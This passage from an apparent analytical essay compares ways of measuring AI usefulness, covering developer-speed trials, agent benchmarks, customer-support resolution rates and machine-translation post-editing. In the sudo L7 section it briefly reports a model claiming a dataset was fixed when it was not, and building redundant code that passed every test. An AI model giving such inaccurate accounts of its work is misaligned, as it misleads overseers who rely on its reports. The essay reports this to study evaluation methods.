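| Developers' belief afterwards | 96 minutes |
| Measured | 143 minutes |

In the checking-and-repair model, these developers had an unusually small $H$ because they knew their projects well enough to work fast by hand. The AI tool had to learn each project's unwritten standards from a prompt. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so much of the time they spent prompting, waiting and reading produced nothing they kept. A newcomer to the same project would work more slowly by hand and might gain from the same tool.

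At the time, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. A slowdown is less surprising given those scores if maintainers would reject half of the passing code, as METR noted when it published the merge study.

Larger experiments with company employees had found gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. A randomly chosen group got GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Developers who used it completed about 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. These results don't contradict METR's, because the developers, the tools and the outcomes all differed. The number of pull requests can rise because people work faster or because they split their work into smaller pieces.

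### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial. As METR (2026) reports, the point estimates now favored AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
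| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers even the central estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back certain tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

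A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some people for reasons unrelated to AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long either job had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. For these reasons METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" about how much larger.

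*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the missing part. The overall speed-up in the data is about 6%, and estimates range from 5% to 25% across kinds of task and developer. Weighting the results toward the groups most likely to be missing gives about 20%, but the reanalysis deliberately uses assumptions that favor high speed-ups. It also can't estimate the effect on tasks that nobody submitted.

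The trial had problems because developers had already adopted AI tools. Once developers depend on a tool, those who benefit most are the least willing to work without it for an experiment, so randomized measures of time saved become less reliable at the point when employers most want them.

### A stricter test of engineering judgment

Tasks in SWE-bench Verified start from a clear description of a problem, and automated tests check the result. The requests in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) are more like those a senior engineer gets, such as "Make this faster", and the agent has to discover what could go wrong. The benchmark has 60 tasks, most of them in private production code, with 1,287 rubric criteria in total. Staff-level engineers wrote each task around a point where a leading model had failed. An AI grader runs the code and reads the agent's record of its work and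 its final report.

The criteria include 374, about six per task, that are serious enough that missing any one fails the attempt. More than half of these concern something other than whether the code works. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%. Thirteen of the 19 models passed less than 19%.

A user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation between organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had seen the relevant code while working. Scored by tests alone, the work would count as fully complete. A maintainer would probably have to read the new code and then delete it, so the time saved is negative. In another task, Opus repaired more of a faulty dataset than Sonnet did but failed because it said the problem was fixed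 when part of it remained.

Heiner and colleagues also compute a partial-credit score that weights each criterion by severity, but the leaderboard shows only the pass rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the failed work was salvageable. If the six or so decisive criteria were independent, a pass rate of 52.2% would imply that Fable 5.2 met each one about 90% of the time. Errors usually cluster, so the real figure is probably lower. In the donation task, even a high partial score would be misleading, because the way to fix the work is to discard the code.

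### What agents finish alone at OpenAI

Tests like these use specially prepared tasks, but OpenAI has begun to publish results for tasks that its researchers delegate in the course of their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention from the company's November report. The last two rows below are rough estimates, made by fitting METR's curve through the two published rates for each month and assuming that typical tasks in the two ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

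| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to METR's trend, but it was less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so a researcher could delegate bigger jobs in October than in March but still had to check nearly everything.

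Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison and concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do at work. One such extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September, 133 times the implied figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's tasks. But the 26.7 hours comes from converting another index of AI capability into a time horizon, and METR's own 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, as in the illustration above, the gap is nearer 25 to 35 times, which is still very large.

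Several things besides overly easy benchmarks could explain it. A delegated task may be vague, depend on facts only the researcher knows, or be impossible. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, as The Rundown AI points out, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the same OpenAI report, gives a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs, while agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

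An agent's work can still be valuable when a person has to intervene. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A count of tasks that agents finished alone would exclude these, even if a researcher spent only ten minutes redirecting the agent and got six hours' worth of work from it.

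### How much code AI writes

Some companies report a simpler figure, the share of their code that AI writes. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Google DeepMind said that month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure measures who typed the code. In the bookkeeper's near-miss batch, the agent did close to 100% of the writing, but its full-pass rate is zero. DeepMind's figure is nearer to a full-pass rate, since only about 12% of changes needed no human contribution, although the contribution to the others could be anything from one remark to a rewrite.

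Anthropic has published a second measure that comes closer to measuring delegation. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude led a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

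The effect on the pace of work is smaller still. Anthropic reported in its filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR found that the company's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

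Forty-five times the code can plausibly yield only twice the progress. When code takes little effort to produce, agents write longer code and more of it, including tools and experiments that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Progress also requires computing power and good choices about what to try, and OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgment. The share of code written by agents is probably still the best available measure of adoption at these companies, but it can be near its ceiling while the time saved is modest.

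### Use and jobs

In software, pass rates on coding tests and developers' own beliefs about time saved both predicted adoption better than the best measurement of time saved. In early 2025 pass rates were rising fast, and developers believed that AI was saving them a fifth of their time, but METR's trial found that it made them slower. Use of coding agents still spread during 2025, and by February 2026 Claude Code authored about 4% of commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR.

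Time saved may still matter for adoption. METR's 16 developers were experts working on code they knew very well, and the company experiments suggest that other programmers were already benefiting. People may also have adopted the tools because they expected them to improve, or because supervising an agent is less tiring than typing, a benefit that measurements of time don't capture.

Use at OpenAI grew while agents still needed a lot of supervision. Before June 2026, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as people worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, according to OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day by October, a month when agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone. People who could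 check the results evidently used agents heavily even with a full-pass rate well below 50%.

Employment has followed none of these measures closely. In a 2025 study of US payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers had held up. The fall began too early for a time horizon to have predicted it, since GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Interest rates were also rising, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree, so AI may account for only part of the decline.

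Test scores would not have predicted the split by age either, because they don't measure whose work an agent replaces. The split fits the finding that agents write code well but are bad at deciding what to build, if junior developers do more of the coding. It would also fit a hiring freeze, because when a company stops recruiting, its youngest age group shrinks first.

The payroll records end when the best models had horizons of about two hours, so they can't show how employers have responded to agents with horizons of 27 hours. More recent signs of what employers might do are mostly hypothetical. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. This shows how much they value the tools, but a team that gets more done per person may also have reason to hire.

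## Customer support: cases resolved without a person and cases handled per hour

Support departments measured both completion and speed long before they had AI, and they now apply both measures to AI. Companies report the resolution rate of chatbots that deal with customers directly, which is the share of conversations closed without a person. When AI helps human staff, they count the cases each person resolves per hour.

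The resolution rate is a kind of full-pass rate, but usually only the customer judges whether the answer was good enough. The software has to infer that judgment from what the customer does next.

### What counts as a resolution

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, publishes detailed rules for its AI agent, Fin. As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom records a confirmed resolution if the customer replies with something like "that helped", and an assumed one if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more. It bills for both:

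| What happens | Intercom's record | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Customer says the answer helped | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Customer leaves in silence after an answer | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Customer asks for more help, Fin requests details, customer goes quiet | Resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin follows a set procedure that ends by passing the case to a person | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
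| Fin escalates because the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated | Escalation | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never answers | Abandoned | None |

The second and third rows can include people who gave up. Intercom confirms that it charges for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates the case. It also cancels the charge if a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help. The rule doesn't mention customers who phone or start a new conversation, so their original cases presumably still count as resolved.

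Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations, of which 200 end in confirmed resolutions and 400 in assumed ones, where the customer went silent. The reported rate is 60%. If a quarter of the silent customers gave up, the true rate is 50%, and if half did, it is 40%. The company could find out by surveying some of them or by checking whether they got in touch again another way. It could also raise the reported rate without improving any answers, by making it harder to reach a person.

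Satisfaction ratings help only a little in judging whether AI resolved a case. In *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026), the technology chief of Lunar, a Nordic online bank, says that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation and that 70% of those get the top rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. If every customer left a rating, AI would have closed 56% of all sessions with the top rating. But customers who give up on a chatbot may be less likely to rate it.

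### Paying for each resolved case

Under pure per-resolution pricing, the buyer pays only for finished cases, so the seller bears the cost of failed attempts. AutomationBench likewise gives no credit for partial progress. According to Stripe, which provides Intercom's billing software, Intercom did not charge for each employee using the product because its revenue would then fall as the product improved. For example, Fin might let a company with 1,000 support staff manage with 200.

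The low price makes even a mediocre agent worth buying. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts the usual price of an AI resolution at $0.99 to $1.50, and the cost of a human one at roughly $10 to $15. In the example above, the 600 billed resolutions cost $594. If 500 are genuine and each replaces a $10 human case, the company saves $5,000 in human support costs. It would break even with only 60 genuine resolutions, provided the other customers came back to a person instead of taking their business elsewhere.

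On GDPval, long reviews used up much of the time that GPT-5 could have saved. In customer support, customers check the chatbot's answers themselves, so the company doesn't pay for checking, and those who say they are dissatisfied go to a person anyway. Companies therefore have good reason to adopt a chatbot even if it fails most of the time, although customers lose time when it does.

Intercom's current terms are less strict than charging only for completed cases. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* reports that under the original 2023 terms, Intercom charged $0.99 only when a customer confirmed that the answer had worked. Now it also charges if the customer doesn't reply after Fin's answer. Intercom also charges for procedure handoffs, which is a form of partial credit. If Fin checks a customer's identity, finds the order and passes the refund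 to an employee as instructed, Intercom charges the same $0.99 as for a finished case. It leaves these handoffs out of Fin's resolution rate, so a company can't work out that rate from its bill.

### Why a 60% resolution rate can save 27% of the work

Resolution rates count every case equally, but the cases a chatbot can close tend to be the short ones. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 conversations would take an employee 5 minutes each, and the other 400 would take 20. Without AI, employees would spend 11,000 minutes on them. If the chatbot resolves all the short cases and none of the long ones, 8,000 minutes of work remain. The resolution rate is 60%, but the company needs only 27% fewer employee hours.

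Before the chatbot, the average case took 11 minutes, so each employee handled about 5.5 an hour. Afterwards, every case left for employees would take 20 minutes, so each employee would handle three an hour without working any more slowly. A manager who tracked only cases per hour might conclude that AI had reduced productivity.

### AI suggestions for human agents

Studying AI that assists people avoids this problem, as long as the mix of cases stays the same. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used data from 5,172 human support agents at a large company that sells business software. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States by chat. The AI tool, built on GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

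The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's performance after getting access with the change among agents who did not yet have it, adjusting for experience and differences between months. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the result if they chose people who were about to improve anyway. However, the effects on productivity were similar in a small randomized pilot.

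Agents with access resolved 15% more cases per hour. The three main numbers were:

| | Average before AI | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points |
| Chats resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |

The increase in chats per hour accounts for the whole published gain in resolved cases per hour. Resolved cases per hour are chats per hour multiplied by the share resolved, so the faster pace in the table would give 2.77 × 0.82, or 2.27 per hour, even with no change in the share resolved. The 1.3-point rise in that share was not statistically significant. An evaluation that scored only whether each case was resolved would have found almost no benefit from the tool.

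The gains varied widely with support agents' skill and experience. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more cases per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. Agents in their first month also gained a lot, but those with more than a year in the job did not gain. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

The best agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of their cases and got slightly lower customer ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents had little to learn from the tool, which was trained partly on top performers' chats, and may have accepted its adequate replies instead of writing better ones. They found that strong and weak agents followed its suggestions about equally often. By contrast, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the lowest-performing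 fifth of agents followed 39% of suggestions and the highest-performing fifth 18%.

Newer tools can carry out steps as well as suggest text. Advisers at L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), handling time per case fell by 64%. By comparison, 15% more cases per hour means about 13% less time per case. A company's before-and-after figure is weaker evidence than a study with a comparison group, but a saving much larger than 13% is plausible when the tool also carries out the steps.

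### Klarna

Klarna (2024), a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, announced in February that its OpenAI-powered assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, reduced repeat inquiries by 25%, and cut the time customers needed from 11 minutes to under 2.

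The two-thirds figure is the share of chats the assistant handled, not the share it resolved. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the answers worked, since repeat inquiries would include at least some of the customers who left without saying their problem was unsolved and came back later.

If anything, the 700 figure looks low. It implies that each agent handles about 3,300 conversations a month, or roughly one every three minutes over 160 working hours. If each conversation had needed 11 minutes of an agent's full attention, the assistant would have replaced more than 2,600 people. Klarna may have allowed for agents who handle several chats at once, or the assistant may have taken mostly short cases. The 11 minutes includes the customer's wait as well as the agent's work, so the drop from 11 minutes to 2 doesn't measure the labor saved.

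Fortune (2024) reported that the success of Klarna's assistant seemed to have changed how the company hired, with engineers the main exception, and TechRadar described a recruitment freeze. By May 2025 Klarna was hiring customer support staff again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered.

Klarna kept the assistant when it returned to human staff. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, people would provide a premium service while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna has also tested recruiting its own customers as support agents who log in when demand is high. By early 2026 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 human agents, about a fifth more than in 2024, though some of that growth may reflect more customer inquiries.

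Klarna has since gone beyond answering questions. On November 17, 2026, it gave a small group of users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026).

The 2024 figures predicted continued use of the assistant well, but poorly predicted whether Klarna could do without human support staff. This is because an average across millions of chats gives little weight to the few in which a customer badly wants to talk to a person.

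### Call center jobs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went much further than Klarna, saying customer support jobs would be "totally gone", according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). Worldwide call center headcount is only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any quarter from 2009 until then.

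If every company had matched Klarna's two-thirds share, and if all cases took equally long and demand stayed the same, call centers would have needed 67% fewer people. If every agent had instead resolved 15% more cases per hour, call centers would have needed 13% fewer. The second prediction is much closer to 5.3%, and 9% growth in cases would account for the difference. The match is partly luck, because some call centers use no AI and others use much stronger tools than the one from 2020.

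By contrast, employment in contact centers and related business services grew from 1.62 million to 1.68 million in 2025 in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced support, according to the country's industry association (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association's president said this growth counters the idea that AI displaces workers. But hiring might have been stronger without AI (The Straits Times 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*). The total also covers accounting, human resources and content moderation, so not all of the 60,000 or so new jobs were in customer support.

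Offshoring can explain much of the difference between the global and Philippine figures. A company that cuts 12 jobs in Ohio and adds seven in Manila has five fewer employees overall, but its Philippine office grows. AI may encourage such moves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool improved agents' English, particularly outside the United States, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier.

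Offshoring can't fully explain the decline, though. The decline began in high-income countries, but Revelio Labs also finds that call center employment in middle-income countries has stalled or fallen since ChatGPT's release, while other office work there kept growing. The two had moved together before then. A general economic slowdown should have affected both, so the business cycle is a less likely cause. The comparison doesn't rule out a change specific to customer support, such as companies cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

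The study's large gains for novices could lead companies to hire more people without experience, since they become useful sooner, or to decide they need fewer of them. US payroll data show weaker hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Revelio Labs finds that among people in middle-income countries who leave call centers for other jobs, only 10.8% move to better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data, while half move to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

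Philippine growth is also slowing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes an industry whose export revenue is still rising while employment growth weakens. In 2025, revenue from contact centers and related services grew 6.9% and jobs grew about 4%, so revenue per worker rose about 3%. For 2026, the association forecasts growth of 5.3% in revenue and 2.8% in jobs, which implies a rise of about 2% in revenue per worker. If the association expected AI to replace workers faster, its forecasts should show revenue per worker rising faster too. It seems instead to expect weaker demand, perhaps because US proposals to discourage offshoring have made clients hesitate.

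## Machine translation: publishable output and editing time

Translators have worked with machine drafts since the 1960s, and researchers began arguing about how to measure success almost as early. In 1960 many of them were trying to build a system that could produce publishable translations by itself. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University who in 1952 was perhaps the only person working mainly on machine translation, wanted them to aim instead for drafts that a person could correct cheaply.

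### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel argued that a translation system could not promise a qualified translator's quality without a human editor. In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A translation program had only a dictionary and rules of grammar, and Bar-Hillel thought it was hopeless to try to give it everything that people know. He concluded that the system would need an editor even if such sentences turned up only occasionally.

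Today's language models can translate the sentence correctly, so Bar-Hillel was wrong about what a program could ever do. His point about partial success has held up better. Suppose a Russian sentence has 20 words, and a program settles the meaning of 16 but leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining fifth of the words to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, even though the program has already cut the number of possible versions of the sentence from tens of thousands to about 80.

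In a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he also warned against smooth text that was right about 95% of the time, because readers could not tell which 5% was wrong. He preferred a machine that gave the editor several options when the right translation was uncertain. The practical goal was then to divide the work between machine and editor so that it cost less than human translation.

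### ALPAC's figures

US government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research over the following years and the few before, and then asked a committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whether it was worthwhile. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as useful output without human editing, and concludes that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. ALPAC also compared the cost of edited machine output with the alternatives:

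| Russian-to-English translation | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force machine output, edited | $36 |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Contract translators | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency using freelancers | $16 |

The last price is per 1,000 English words and the others are per 1,000 Russian words. English translations of Russian usually contain more words than the original, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

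Post-editing, or correcting a machine draft, made up 31% of the machine system's cost, about $11 per 1,000 words, according to an appendix published by the National Academies. Even flawless output would therefore have cost about $25 per 1,000 words, largely because staff still had to combine the final text with its figures and equations. The system was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document.

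In one test, machine translations of physics papers were harder to read than human translations even after editing. Readers of the edited versions were 11% slower, and their comprehension was 13% lower.

ALPAC also timed 23 translators as they translated one passage from a Russian book on cybernetics and corrected a machine draft of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, so the drafts saved no time overall. But with the drafts, the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. The customer support study also found the largest gains among the least skilled workers.

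Eleven of the 20 translators who replied were willing to post-edit regularly at a lower rate, six of them for half their usual rate or less. Only one of the 11 post-edited fast enough to earn as much per hour as before. Translators greatly outnumbered the available jobs at the time, which may be why they would accept a pay cut for work that took just as long.

### METEO and a very small unit of work

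Canada had more success by choosing an easier kind of text, weather bulletins. In May 1977 its government began using METEO, a system from the University of Montreal, to translate them from English into French. Kittredge (1981) describes METEO as the first system to translate large quantities of unedited text with output that normally needed no revision.

Weather bulletins have a small vocabulary and a telegraphic style, so METEO could analyze most sentences completely. When a sentence contained an unknown word or an ambiguous construction, METEO rejected the whole sentence and sent it to a translator. This was close to what Bar-Hillel had recommended, and little checking was needed because people dealt only with the rejected sentences. But translators could not correct a sentence that METEO had wrongly passed, which Thouin, in *The METEO System* (1982), considered unwise.

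METEO's success rate depends heavily on the unit of work. The weather office had 18,000 words a day to translate and submitted about 11,000 of them to METEO. The last row uses the workload of the government's whole Translation Bureau, which was 276 million words in 1981–82:

| Text | Share METEO translated without a person |
|---|---|
| Bulletins submitted to it | 80% |
| Everything the weather office translated | 49% |
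| Everything the Translation Bureau translated | about 1% |

METEO let the weather office extend its French service across Canada without hiring anyone. Before it was introduced, few translators stayed longer than six months because the bulletins were so repetitive. A few years later, all but one had been there for at least two or three years.

The same university group then tried to automate the translation of aircraft maintenance manuals. *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (Macklovitch, 1984) reports that revisers in a 1980 evaluation rated the new system's translations at about 80% of the human score. But the system produced nothing for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries, and the revisers had to translate those themselves. The final text cost 18.3 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation. Adding a term to the dictionary cost about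 $49. The government gave up on the system in 1981.

Three commercial systems in a follow-up test almost always produced a translation, and editing it cost less than human translation. But many of the sentences were bad, and revisers found the drafts arduous to correct and often retranslated from the original. The aircraft system skipped some sentences but translated the others well. Scoring the systems only by the share of text translated would have ranked the commercial ones higher, despite the revisers' complaints.

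METEO's approach never spread to most translation. A version for the 1996 Olympics translated weather reports with 93.2% accuracy, and two meteorologists could correct as much text in a day as nine translators would normally produce. But its developers, Chandioux and Grimaila, wrote in *"Specialized" Machine Translation* (1996) that such custom-built systems were unsuitable for most translation work.

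### Edit distance and editing speed

Companies that translate all kinds of text need some way to measure how useful an imperfect draft is. Many use edit distance, which measures how much an editor changes:

$$\text{edit distance} = \frac{\text{fewest edits that turn the draft into the final text}}{\text{length of the final text}}$$

Some versions of edit distance count characters and others count words. Suppose a program mistakes the playpen in Bar-Hillel's example for a writing pen and translates the sentence as "La boîte était dans le stylo". The editor changes *stylo* to *parc*, which is one word in six, or 17%. Typing the correction takes two seconds, but noticing the mistake takes longer because the editor has to read the earlier sentences. An editor can also replace a wrong term throughout a manual with one command, which adds hundreds of edits to the count but takes almost no time.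 In the checking-and-repair model, edit distance measures part of the repair but doesn't measure the checking.

The alternative is to time the translators. Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues did this with four translators at a Swiss bank in *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Each translator had an hour on each of four German texts and could use their usual software, which reuses passages from past work. For two of the texts, they also had drafts from a neural network trained on existing translations.

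| | Words per hour without machine drafts | With machine drafts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into French | 585 | 934 | +60% |
| Into Italian | 453 | 495 | +9% |

Two experts rated each translation without knowing which had started as machine drafts, and found no loss of quality. The Italian gain was not statistically significant, and one of the two Italian translators worked 8% more slowly with the drafts. Four translators are too few to separate differences between languages from differences between individuals.

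In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed a translation company's records, covering 90 million words and 879 translators. Post-editing raised the average speed by 66%, or about 40% less time per word. The change in speed ranged from +130% for French into English to −7% for English into Swedish. For English into Polish, post-editing was 18% faster on average, but 4% slower when extreme values were excluded.

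These figures may overstate the savings for translation in general, because the company chose which texts to post-edit and would have picked those that suited machine translation. The software also stopped the clock after two minutes without activity, so it missed longer periods of research. A second translator revised every text, and revision was 38% faster for post-edited work. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better or the revisers less careful with them. If the revisers were less careful, some of the time saved came from skipping checks, as with the analyst in Lijo's example who finished in six minutes.

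#### How well edits predict time

Terribile found that edit distance did not correlate strongly with editing speed and could not be used in its place. Earlier, smaller studies had found some strong correlations for statistical systems, which preceded neural systems, but only weak or moderate correlations for neural systems.

More fluent drafts may be part of the reason. Läubli and colleagues cite a study of subtitles in which switching from statistical to neural translation reduced editing by 26%, as measured by edit distance. Another study, of educational texts, found that the switch saved no time, because the neural drafts were more fluent but had more omissions, additions and mistranslations. The studies used different kinds of text, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the second found the problem Bar-Hillel had warned about.

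Edit distance also depends on the editor. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators had an average edit rate of 8.0 on machine-translated abstracts, while the rate for experts in language technology was more than 10 points higher, possibly because translators are more used to post-editing guidelines. Automatic quality scores are no better a guide to editing effort. *DivEMT* (2022) found that Vietnamese drafts scored well but needed more editing than drafts in most of the other languages tested.

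The share of sentences that a translator leaves unchanged may be more informative. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports a 63% time saving overall, though individual translators' speed changed by anywhere from −7% to +410%. Translators who left more sentences unchanged gained more speed. This share is a full-pass rate for single sentences, so completion can track time saved when the unit is small enough. But careless translators also accept more sentences and work faster, which would produce the same correlation.

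### Rates, pay and jobs

By 2020 post-editing had become the most common way to translate on Memsource, a translation software platform, according to figures Terribile cites. It was less common at the company Terribile studied, where it accounted for 26% of the words.

Translators usually charge by the word, so the effect on their hourly income depends on whether their gain in speed makes up for the lower rate. At Terribile's average speed gain of 66%, a translator would earn the same per hour at 60% of the full rate. If a company paid everyone that rate, the average French-to-English translator would earn 38% more per hour and the average English-to-Swedish translator 44% less. Some companies instead set pay by edit distance, which can penalize careful work on good drafts because a translator may read every sentence and find nothing to change.

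Translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked around 2010 and then declined, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026). Growth in the number of translators nearly stopped at about the same time, as Google Translate became popular. More recently, the number has fallen.

Something else might have caused these trends, so Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared different parts of the United States. They found that translator employment declined where more people adopted Google Translate after its release as a phone app in 2010. Their full study compared 695 local labor markets.

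Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants or foreign trade. The study therefore uses an instrumental variable, something that affects use of the app but should have no other connection with translators' jobs. It also includes placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Both supported the original result. The estimate may still be too small, because many translators work remotely. If a client in a high-use area stops hiring a translator who lives in a low-use area, the difference between the two areas shrinks.

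Clients can now also use language models instead of hiring translators. In 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo replaced some of its contract translators with AI, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### Translation that nobody would have paid for

Much of the text that machines translate would never have been given to a human translator. ALPAC had already faced a similar problem when demand for one program's free translations was five times what the program could supply. It refused to treat this as a shortage because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable".

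Around 1981 there was talk of using METEO to translate weather forecasts from the northeastern United States for French-speaking Canadians, which would have added 230,000 words a day. At 2,000 words a day each, 115 translators would have been needed to do that work, but nobody planned to hire translators for it. Anyone who counted the extra words as lost human work would have predicted a large displacement where there was none.

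Other uses do replace paid work even though the output is neither publishable nor edited. A company might once have paid to have a supplier's letter translated, but now an employee pastes it into Google Translate to get the gist. A study of post-editing time would miss this because nobody edits the translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for staff who knew Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. Some of those jobs probably involved reading or writing simple messages, for which a rough translation is often enough.

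### Which measure gave earlier warning

Editing time was an earlier indicator of adoption than publishable output. Several of the figures below come from Läubli and colleagues' summary of past experiments. The 2018 figures are converted from changes in speed.

| Study | Type of system | Change in time compared with translating by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1966, cybernetics | Rule-based | None on average |
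| 1994, user manuals | Rule-based | −7% on paper, +20% on a computer |
| 2008–2011, subtitles and software | Statistical | Up to −40% |
| 2018, a novel | Statistical | −15% |
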